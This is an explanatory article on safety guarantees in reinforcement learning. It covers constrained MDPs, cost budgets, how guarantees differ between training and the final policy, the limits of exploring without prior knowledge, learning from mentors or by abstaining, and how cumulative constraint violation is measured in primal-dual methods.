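# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when the training data include unsafe trajectories

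## What a safety guarantee promises, and for which phase

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay below a limit while the agent pursues its task. Its intended uses include robots, self-driving cars, power grids and medical treatment, and many of its methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the limit will hold. Because agents learn by trial and error, however, their training data often include runs that exceeded the limit. Whether a guarantee still holds with such data depends first on what it covers.

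### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery robot, its position, speed and nearby obstacles). It chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. The agent chooses according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. One run of a policy is an episode, and its step-by-step record is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward.

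The agent does not know at first which actions work, so it has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows to learn about the environment. A common method is to pick an action at random some fraction of the time. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and could hit a person working nearby.

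Researchers had worked on this danger for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made it a standard topic in AI safety. The paper listed "safe exploration" among five research problems about accidents. Its fictional cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues granted that engineers can often program an agent to avoid dangerous cases, for example by giving a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it comes too near the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

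### Costs and budgets

A designer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In OpenAI's example, a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving becomes the best policy. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, that even if a fixed penalty yields a careful policy by the end of training, it does not ensure careful behaviour during training.

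Harm therefore gets its own number. The cost $c(s,a)$ measures the harm of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and is never negative. The budget $d$ is the most cost that the designer allows. An unsafe trajectory is one that exceeds the budget or enters a forbidden state. The standard model that combines reward and cost is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. For episodes of $H$ steps, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

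$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d .$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories $\pi$ might produce. Some versions also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Discounting is easy to overlook in a safety claim, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts only 37% as much as the same crash at the start.

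The formula separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Ray et al. point out that it does not by itself describe how an agent could keep to acceptable policies while it is still learning. Turning the CMDP into a guarantee requires specifying the quantity limited, the phase covered, the level of confidence, and the assumptions behind the proof.

### What the guarantee limits

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways to write the safety constraint. For judging a claim, three families matter most:

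- a limit on expected total cost, as in the CMDP above;
- a limit on the probability that an episode contains any violation, for example at most 0.1%;
- a rule that no violation occurs, with probability one.

Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, and an episode has a cost of 100 if it crashes and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the policy meets a budget of 1. But its crash probability is ten times a limit of 0.1%, and it violates a rule that forbids crashes altogether. Over 1,000 episodes, it would be expected to crash about ten times while still satisfying the guarantee on expected cost.

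Another policy might never crash but scrape a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1. It has the same expected cost, so the CMDP treats the two policies as equally safe. A policy can therefore offset rare catastrophes against a large number of harmless runs, a weakness that *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls "expectation myopia".

Lowering the budget also lowers the maximum probability of a large cost. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a policy with expected cost $d$ incurs a cost of 100 or more with probability at most $d/100$. The crashing policy reaches this bound exactly. To enforce the 0.1% limit this way, the designer would have to lower the budget from 1 to 0.1, which would also rule out the policy that only scrapes walls.

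Changing the cost is more precise. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost equals the probability of a crash, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes. A budget of 0.001 then matches the 0.1% limit exactly.

The expected number of forbidden steps and the probability of entering the forbidden region can differ when an agent can stay in the region for several steps. The expected number is always at least as large as the probability, so a limit on the number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build a cost function whose undiscounted constraint implies a chosen limit on violation probability. However, a policy can meet a limit on the probability and still fail the same limit on the expected number. For example, a policy that enters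 the region in 0.1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps meets a probability limit of 0.001, but its expected number of forbidden steps is 0.05. The constraint therefore gives a valid guarantee but rejects some policies that were safe enough.

A rule with no exceptions requires a cost budget of zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for this in *SB-TRPO* for settings where any cost means catastrophe. They object to the habit of testing algorithms with a positive budget, such as 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They accept positive budgets for milder costs such as wear or battery use.

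Their argument persuasively describes what designers want, but a zero budget is not always attainable. Wachi and his co-authors observe that requiring rules to hold with probability one usually lowers the reward. In some models, no policy can satisfy such rules. For example, if normally distributed disturbances affect all the state variables, the next state has some chance of falling in any region, including a forbidden one. A guarantee for such a system has to limit an average or a probability.

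Limits can also apply to single steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It therefore sets a threshold for each action that depends partly on the remaining budget and time. Wachi and his co-authors prove the underlying equivalence, that the total cost of a single trajectory stays within the budget if and only if no step costs more than the budget remaining at that step.

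### Which phase it covers

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers two different requirements, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) separates. In safe deployment, only the optimised policy must satisfy the constraint, and training may violate it. In safe exploration, every policy in the sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$ that training produces must satisfy it. A final-policy guarantee therefore covers only the policy that learning returns, whereas a training-time guarantee covers every policy run while data are being collected.

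Suppose an algorithm trains for 10,000 episodes, crashes 500 times in the first 1,000, and returns a policy that never crashes again. It meets even the strictest guarantee about the final policy. But if each crash has a cost of 100, the average cost over training was 5 per episode, five times a budget of 1. Ray et al. recommend that researchers report both the final policy's cost and the cost over training, and that they calculate the training cost from everything the agent did during training, not from separate test runs.

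Guarantees for the final policy are much more common than guarantees for training, at least for expected cost. Among the algorithms the 2024 survey lists as learning by interacting with an environment under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a proof of safety both during and after training. Several others have a proof only for the policy they converge to, and most, including the widely used ones, have no formal safety guarantee. Training-time proofs are common when every step must be safe with probability one. Seven of the eight algorithms listed under a fixed per-step threshold have such a proof, but they require more prior knowledge of the system.

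Safety during training also requires the policy to remain safe indefinitely from any state it reaches while exploring. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) rules out meeting this requirement by ending the experiment just before the agent reaches an unsafe state. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not yet hit anything, but it will still crash after the experiment ends.

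Operation, when people use the policy, is a separate phase because conditions change and because risk accumulates over time. Amodei and his co-authors describe a robot whose cleaning methods suit an office but are dangerous on a factory floor, so a proof of safety in the office does not apply to the factory. Risk accumulates even if conditions stay the same. If a guarantee limits the chance of a crash to 0.1% per episode, a policy at that limit has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 1,000 independent episodes. A limit per episode is therefore a different promise from a limit over a machine's service life, and a buyer probably cares about the latter.

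### Confidence and assumptions

The confidence level is the probability, over the randomness in the learning process, that the whole guarantee holds. It is easy to confuse with a limit on the probability of a crash. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode and for the returned policy, with confidence $1-2\delta$, where the user picks $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 0.025 gives 95% confidence, so the guarantee may fail in up to 5% of training runs. In the other runs it limits only the average cost, so a run in which the guarantee holds could still use the policy that crashes once in 100 episodes.

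Vignola and her co-authors' confidence level applies to all episodes jointly. A separate 95% guarantee for each of 1,000 episodes would be far weaker, since it would allow about 50 episodes with an over-budget policy.

A safety guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy for a system that might behave in any way. Their proof requires a preliminary model of the system with a known bound on its error. It also requires at least one strictly safe policy for every system within that bound, meaning a policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin.

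In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) likewise start with a cautious policy that they assume is safe. During each episode, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and switches to the cautious policy when the sum reaches the budget. The proof depends on the estimate being valid, which requires known limits on how abruptly the system can respond and a learned model whose error bars contain the system's true behavior.

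Here are the guarantees from three of these papers, broken into their parts:

| Work | Quantity limited | Phase | Confidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected discounted cost | Every training episode | $1-\delta$ | Bell-curve noise; smooth dynamics with known bounds; accurate error bars; a safe policy at the start |
| Vignola and colleagues | Expected total cost | Every training episode and the returned policy | $1-2\delta$ | Bell-curve noise; a prior model with a known error bound; a strictly safe policy |
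| Wagner and colleagues | Any cost at all, with probability one | Final policy only | None stated for a finite run | Finitely many states and actions; exact updates; a zero-cost policy exists |

The last row has the strictest constraint, but it is the least useful in practice to someone training on a real machine. Its theorem guarantees only that cost approaches zero as the number of updates goes to infinity, so the policy may still have a nonzero cost whenever training stops. The practical version of the algorithm approximates the exact updates, and the proof for it is weaker, showing only local improvement. The paper also assumes that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting where any violations can be contained.

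### Where unsafe data come from

That assumption shows why the origin of an unsafe trajectory matters as much as its contents. The same recorded crash can refute one guarantee and have no bearing on another.

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so it does not violate a guarantee against harm during training. Ray and his co-authors note that most successes of reinforcement learning have relied on simulators for this reason. When training is simulated, the guarantee that matters is the one about operation, because the real system may differ from the simulated one. *SPiDR* (2025) links violations after deployment to uncertainty about this gap, and its method raises the simulated cost wherever the estimated gap is large. Simulated harm can still be useful. Wendl and his co-authors let their learner try dangerous behaviour in a learned model of the environment while its real episodes stay within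 the budget. Amodei and his co-authors doubted that simulation could ever fully replace real exploration, because many complex situations are too hard to reproduce.

Records from another agent, such as logs of human driving or doctors' treatment decisions, may contain real harm, but the learner did not cause it. Because learning from a fixed dataset involves no new actions in the world, the 2024 survey automatically counts such methods as safe during training. That label provides very little assurance about what an algorithm has learned, since it would apply equally to one that learned a dangerous policy. The unsafe records could undermine the guarantee for the final policy if the learner copies the dangerous behaviour or misjudges actions that are rare in the data.

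An unsafe trajectory produced by the learner's own exploration calls the training-time guarantee directly into question, but whether it refutes the guarantee depends on the quantity being limited. One crash refutes a guarantee of no crashes but not a guarantee about expected cost, since a policy with an expected cost of 1 may occasionally produce a trajectory that costs 100. Refuting an expected-cost guarantee takes an average over many episodes, which is hard to get during training because, as Chemingui and colleagues observe, each update changes the policy and with it the distribution of costs. Such a guarantee is therefore difficult to check from the outside during training, and anyone relying on it is relying mostly on its assumptions.

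Unsafe trajectories during training do not by themselves undermine a guarantee about the final policy. A learner may need them, since García and Fernández describe methods that estimate the risk of a crash by visiting crash states repeatedly. They also conclude that an agent with no outside knowledge cannot avoid dangerous states completely, because it must reach one through random exploration before it can label it dangerous.

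## How many unsafe trials are unavoidable without prior knowledge

García and Fernández conclude that an agent with no outside knowledge cannot avoid every dangerous state. This follows from comparing two environments described in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019). In one, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ sends the agent to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it can never earn any reward. In the other, $b$ earns the reward and $a$ leads to the trap.

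Suppose action $a$ is safe and action $b$ leads to a trap in one environment, while the reverse is true in a second. Before its first action, the agent has no information about which environment it is in, so it chooses $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both. Its risk of entering the trap on that action is $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one environment. Planning cannot remove this risk, because the agent can learn where an action leads only by trying it. The worst-case risk rises to at least 95% if only one of 20 actions is safe and the agent does not know which.

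*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to disaster or to the best outcome available, so the agent cannot safely try it, but cannot ignore it either if it must earn a high reward.

Guaranteeing no violations during training requires some prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses a probability distribution over possible environments. Even with that knowledge, enforcing the safety constraint exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The paper's algorithm instead enforces a lower bound on safety, which keeps the guarantee valid but rules out some safe exploration.

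### Finding every unsafe action

Without such knowledge, a learner can still limit how many unsafe trials it makes, provided that it survives them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a setting that has $K$ actions and no states. Each try of action $a$ causes damage with a fixed probability $\mu_a$, which the learner does not know, and the action is unsafe if $\mu_a$ is above zero. The learner tries actions from a list that starts with all $K$, and drops an action the first time it causes damage. Safe actions never cause damage, so the learner never drops one.

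The price is the learner's exposure, the number of times it takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Let $N_a$ be the number of tries of action $a$ up to and including its first damage. For the first damage to come on try $n$, the first $n-1$ tries must go well and the next must not, which has probability $(1-\mu_a)^{n-1}\mu_a$. This is the geometric distribution. Its mean follows from a short argument. The learner always makes one try, and with probability $1-\mu_a$ it is then back where it started:

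$$\mathbb{E}[N_a] = 1 + (1-\mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_a] = \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

Adding up the $M$ unsafe actions gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \;\le\; \sum_{a=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

It holds throughout training, however the learner chooses among the listed actions, because the learner never retries an action it has dropped.

Suppose there are 20 actions, three of them unsafe:

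| Damage probability | Expected tries until dropped | Share of total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 89% |

Expected exposure is at most 112, and each of the three unsafe actions causes damage exactly once before the learner drops it. A learner that must identify every unsafe action from trials alone cannot avoid these three damage events, because only damage distinguishes an unsafe action from a safe one.

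How long the search takes depends on how often the learner tries each action. Suppose it picks uniformly from its list and no unsafe action has a damage probability below $\mu_{\text{low}}$. After it has dropped $i$ actions, $K-i$ remain, of which $M-i$ are unsafe. The chance of damage in the next round is then at least $\mu_{\text{low}}(M-i)/(K-i)$, and the expected wait is at most the inverse of that. Summing the waits bounds the expected time $T$ until the learner has found every unsafe action:

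$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \frac{K-i}{M-i}.$$

In the example, this sum is (20/3 + 19/2 + 18)/0.01, or about 3,417 rounds. Castellano and his co-authors simplify it to a formula that would give about 2,660, but they wrongly assume that $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$ is less than $\log(M+1)$. For $M=3$, the two sides are 1.83 and 1.39. The formula is therefore not a valid bound in general, although 2,660 is high enough here because the exact expected time is about 1,828 rounds. The sum is higher than the exact time because it treats the dangers of all three unsafe actions as if they were as rare as the third's.

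### Why rare dangers dominate

The learner spends nearly all of those 1,828 rounds finding the action with a 1% damage probability. Once it has dropped the other two unsafe actions, it picks the remaining one in 1 of every 18 rounds and needs 100 tries on average to see damage, which takes 1,800 rounds. Halving an action's damage probability doubles the average number of tries needed to find that it is unsafe.

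The learner also cannot tell, without prior knowledge, when its list contains only safe actions, although the theorem guarantees that this will happen after a finite expected time. An action with a 1% damage probability has a slightly less than 5% chance of causing no damage in 299 tries. So if the learner knows that no danger is rarer than 1%, it can accept an action as safe with 95% confidence after 299 harmless tries. If a danger could be as rare as 0.1%, the same confidence takes 2,995 tries. If the learner has no lower limit on $\mu$, no number of harmless tries is enough, because a small enough damage probability is always consistent with them.

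A learner that needs only one safe action can greatly reduce its exposure. Suppose it tests the 20 actions one at a time in random order and settles on the first to pass 299 tries. It reaches a particular unsafe action only if that action comes before all 17 safe ones, which has a probability of 1/18. Its expected exposure during testing is therefore at most 112/18, or about 6, and the chance that it settles on an unsafe action is about 0.3%. However, the action it settles on may earn little reward. Much of the exposure in the full search comes from the need to compare every action.

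Tolerating some damage makes the search longer. If a damage probability of up to 10% is acceptable, one accident is not enough to rule out an action. Castellano and colleagues instead use a sequential test. It keeps a running score of how much better an action's record fits a damage probability at the limit than one a chosen margin below it, and drops the action when the score passes a threshold. With a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of wrongly dropping an action whose damage probability is at least that far below the limit, the test takes about 145 to 180 tries on average to drop an action right at the limit. Those tries cause roughly 15 to 18 damage events, compared with one under the strict rule.

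### Delayed damage

In sequential problems, damage may come several steps after the action that made it inevitable. For example, a car speeding towards a wall is in an infeasible state once no policy can avoid a violation. Every action it takes from such a state counts towards exposure, so five steps there add at least five to its exposure, even if it crashes only once.

Castellano and his co-authors extend their rule to this case. The learner marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every action is already marked. When damage occurs, the learner can mark only the last action. It can mark the action that led to that state only after marking every action available there, so it identifies unsafe actions backwards from the damage, one layer of states at a time.

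The lag $L$ is the largest number of steps that may pass before an unsafe action's damage can show. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a smallest nonzero transition probability of $\rho$, correcting the same logarithm error gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\bigl(1+\log(|S||A|)\bigr).$$

This also limits expected exposure, which cannot exceed the number of trials. The bound is proportional to $L+1$, and a small $\rho$ has the same effect as a rare danger. In the proof, the learner can sample any action in any state at any time, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a real machine.

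In their experiment, a simulated robot moved around a square room with an obstacle, in a model with 28,224 combinations of state and action. The robot learned which combinations were unsafe over two million episodes of random actions, and any episode could end in a collision. An agent with this knowledge then learned to reach a goal and did so safely in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent succeeded in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to acquire the knowledge, so it shows only how much the knowledge helps once an agent has it.

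In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), from the same group, require a limit on the number of damage events in each trajectory to hold with probability one. For each state and action, they compute the smallest remaining damage budget that makes the action safe. The calculation takes the worst case over every possible next state, so a one-in-a-million transition counts as much as a certain one. It therefore doesn't require exact probabilities, but missing a possible transition can invalidate the result. They contrast this approach with common methods for constraining expected cost, which typically meet the budget only asymptotically and may violate it an unbounded number of times along the way.

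### When one mistake is final

Abandoning an action after it first causes damage doesn't help if that damage destroys the machine or kills someone. Most reinforcement learning theory excludes this possibility. Researchers measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy would have, and usually try to prove that average regret per step falls to zero. To do so, they assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

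One can weaken the goal by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position, however it got there. An agent in a trap then meets the goal, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this weaker goal is dangerous.

They consider all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, with no resets. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the best discounted future reward available in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$, and $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is what policy $\pi$ will earn, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

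$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\; V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The theorem assumes that the agent's expected future reward in the true environment never approaches the maximum possible, which Cohen and his co-authors call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recurring, recognisable chances to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

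The proof again compares environments that look identical to the agent. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a finite number of times and then never again, though the opportunity keeps recurring. Another environment could match every observation so far but give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent cannot rule out that environment, and if it never tries again, it would fall short of the optimum there forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

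A weaker definition of optimality requires only that the average shortfall over time approaches zero. A nearly identical theorem holds for this definition, except that chances of destruction might still recur with a frequency that approaches zero. Three existing agents that have been proven asymptotically optimal face the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

The word "incapacitated" is open to dispute. An agent that had fenced off every cliff would count as incapacitated because it could no longer fall. Cohen and his co-authors argue that a capable agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to act. That is plausible for an agent with broad powers, but less so for a robot in a closed warehouse. The theorem gives no timescale, so it does not predict that any particular machine will fail within its service life.

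The theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour in every environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, is not one of these agents. It may stop exploring when the expected gain no longer justifies the loss. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it does not guarantee safety, because AIXI may still make a fatal mistake before it stops.

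### Asking for help

A mentor can show the agent a safe action so that the agent doesn't have to discover it. Cohen and his co-authors designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the rate at which it asks falls to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Its proof covers only exploration, so Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has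 seen.

Kosoy obtains a stronger result under stricter conditions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action. Because the advisor avoids traps, the agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If its preferred action fails this test, the agent lets the advisor decide. When the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on how often the advisor decides only doubles, while the bound on regret grows eightfold. The agent also discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and then entering a trap.

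Finite lists suit small problems, but a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to judge when old advice still applies. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, with a loss of at most $L$ times the distance between them. They score each round by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the scores to get the probability of surviving all $T$ rounds.

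They prove that even with this assumption, a mentor is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as $T$ grows. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The agent asks about only a small fraction of the regions and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries a tiny risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain. For example, with $L=1$, $T^{3/4}$ regions and one question in each of $\sqrt{T}$ regions, the agent has about a 32% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and about a 2% chance of surviving a million.

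The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent follows the policy that best fits the mentor's answers so far, asks occasional random questions, and always asks when a situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action the agent would take. Both the rate of questions and the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor then fall to zero, though they can fall very slowly. If situations have $n$ dimensions, the number of questions over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. The result matters because it proves that such learning is possible, but it does not guarantee a workable number of questions for a robot with many sensors.

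In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The average regret and the rate at which the agent questions its mentor again approach zero. Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor could meet the guarantee and still be dangerous.

### Abstaining

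A mentor may not be available for every machine. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round the agent either abstains, which always earns zero, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a rate of at most a fixed $L$ as situations become less familiar.

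Abstention helps only if the agent uses it from the start, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss when extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Even then, caution cannot help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose each one is at distance $T$ from the familiar case, and committing earns either 1 everywhere or $1-LT$. An agent that always abstains forgoes a total reward of $T$ if the first is true, whereas one that commits even once loses $LT-1$ if the second is true. As in Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent can find out which is true only by taking the risk.

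Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It commits only within a distance of about $\log T$ from the familiar case, and stops committing in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its average regret falls to zero if situations come independently from one fixed distribution and the agent knows $L$ and the level of noise. But it still learns from real mistakes, each of which can cause a loss of roughly $L\log T$, or about $14L$ when $T$ is a million rounds. The method therefore suits harm of limited size, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model does not include errors that remain irreparable however long the agent runs.

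It also assumes that doing nothing is safe. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but a car in motorway traffic cannot, so it needs a cautious backup policy that is safe to switch to.

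## Allowing a limited number of violations during training

Some projects have no safe backup policy when training starts, and some violations are tolerable. If the cost measures gearbox wear or late deliveries, a designer may accept some over-budget episodes in exchange for a better policy, as long as they are limited. Many theorems provide such a limit, but they add up violations in different ways, and some would allow half of all training episodes to exceed the budget.

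### Signed and positive-part violation

Let $J_c(\pi_k)$ be the expected total cost of the policy that the learner runs in episode $k$, and let $d$ be the budget. Signed cumulative violation adds up the differences between the two, so an episode below the budget offsets one above it. Positive-part violation counts only the overshoots. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{signed} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr), \qquad \text{positive-part} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\}.$$

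Suppose training lasts 10,000 episodes with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The policy's expected cost is 0 in half of the episodes and 50 in the other half. Each safe episode adds −25 to the signed violation and each unsafe one adds 25, so the total is zero. The positive-part violation, which counts only the excess over the budget, is 125,000 because 5,000 episodes exceeded the budget by 25 each.

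Papers usually call the signed version "weak" and the positive-part version "strong". Signed violation is the right measure if only the total matters. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) mentions sensor networks with a limit on average power consumption, where using less power in one hour makes up for using more in another. Signed violation is the wrong measure for driving because, as *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) points out, a driver cannot make up for past crashes by being overly safe later.

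A limit on total positive-part violation, unlike a limit on signed violation, also limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a large amount. If $n$ episodes each exceed the budget by at least $\varepsilon$, they add at least $n\varepsilon$ to the total, so $n$ is at most the total divided by $\varepsilon$.

### Primal-dual learning

Most algorithms for this problem learn a policy and a fine at the same time. The fine $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, and the method looks for a solution to

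$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough fine makes its score as low as one likes, so the best solution has to stay within the budget. Mathematicians call the policy the primal variable and the fine the dual variable.

After each episode, the learner shifts its policy towards actions that earn more once it has paid the fine. It then adjusts the fine using a step size $\eta$:

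$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

The fine rises after an over-budget episode and falls after a safe one.

For example, a delivery van can drive fast, with a reward of 50 and an expected cost of 50, or slowly, with a reward and cost of 0. The budget is 25. Driving fast is better as long as the fine is below 1. The fine starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, and the van always follows the better policy at the current fine, driving slowly if they tie. Each fast episode raises the fine by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so after four of them it reaches 1. The van then drives slowly once, which lowers the fine to 0.75, and keeps alternating between fast and slow episodes from there. After 10,000 episodes, it has driven fast 5,002 times. The signed violation is only 100, but the positive-part violation is 125,050.

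A better policy is for the van to toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two pure policies. Its expected cost is then 25 in every episode, which meets the budget. This version of the algorithm never settles on that policy, because one of the pure policies is better at any fine other than exactly 1. Versions that change the policy gradually have smoother swings, but they can also keep circling the solution without reaching it.

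The fine is essentially a running total of signed violation. Since the update never lets it fall below zero, it is always at least $\eta$ times that total, which gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

In the example, this is 1/0.01 = 100. Proving that the fine stays below some ceiling is therefore enough to limit signed violation. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, this limit grows with $\sqrt{K}$. The argument does not limit the positive part of the violation.

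### Bounds on signed violation

In practice, the learner also has to estimate the costs and transition probabilities. Yonathan Efroni and two co-authors proved in 2020 that the signed violation of a primal-dual method still grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. If training runs for 100 times as many episodes, the limit on total violation becomes ten times larger, while the limit on the average per episode becomes ten times smaller.

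The factor in front of $\sqrt{K}$ matters just as much. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives it as roughly $H^2\sqrt{S^3A}$ for a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where each step costs at most 1. For a toy problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the factor is 20,000. But no episode can cost more than 10, so violation can never exceed $10K$. The theorem improves on this limit only when $20{,}000\sqrt{K}$ is less than $10K$, which takes more than four million episodes, even without the constants and logarithms that the formula omits.

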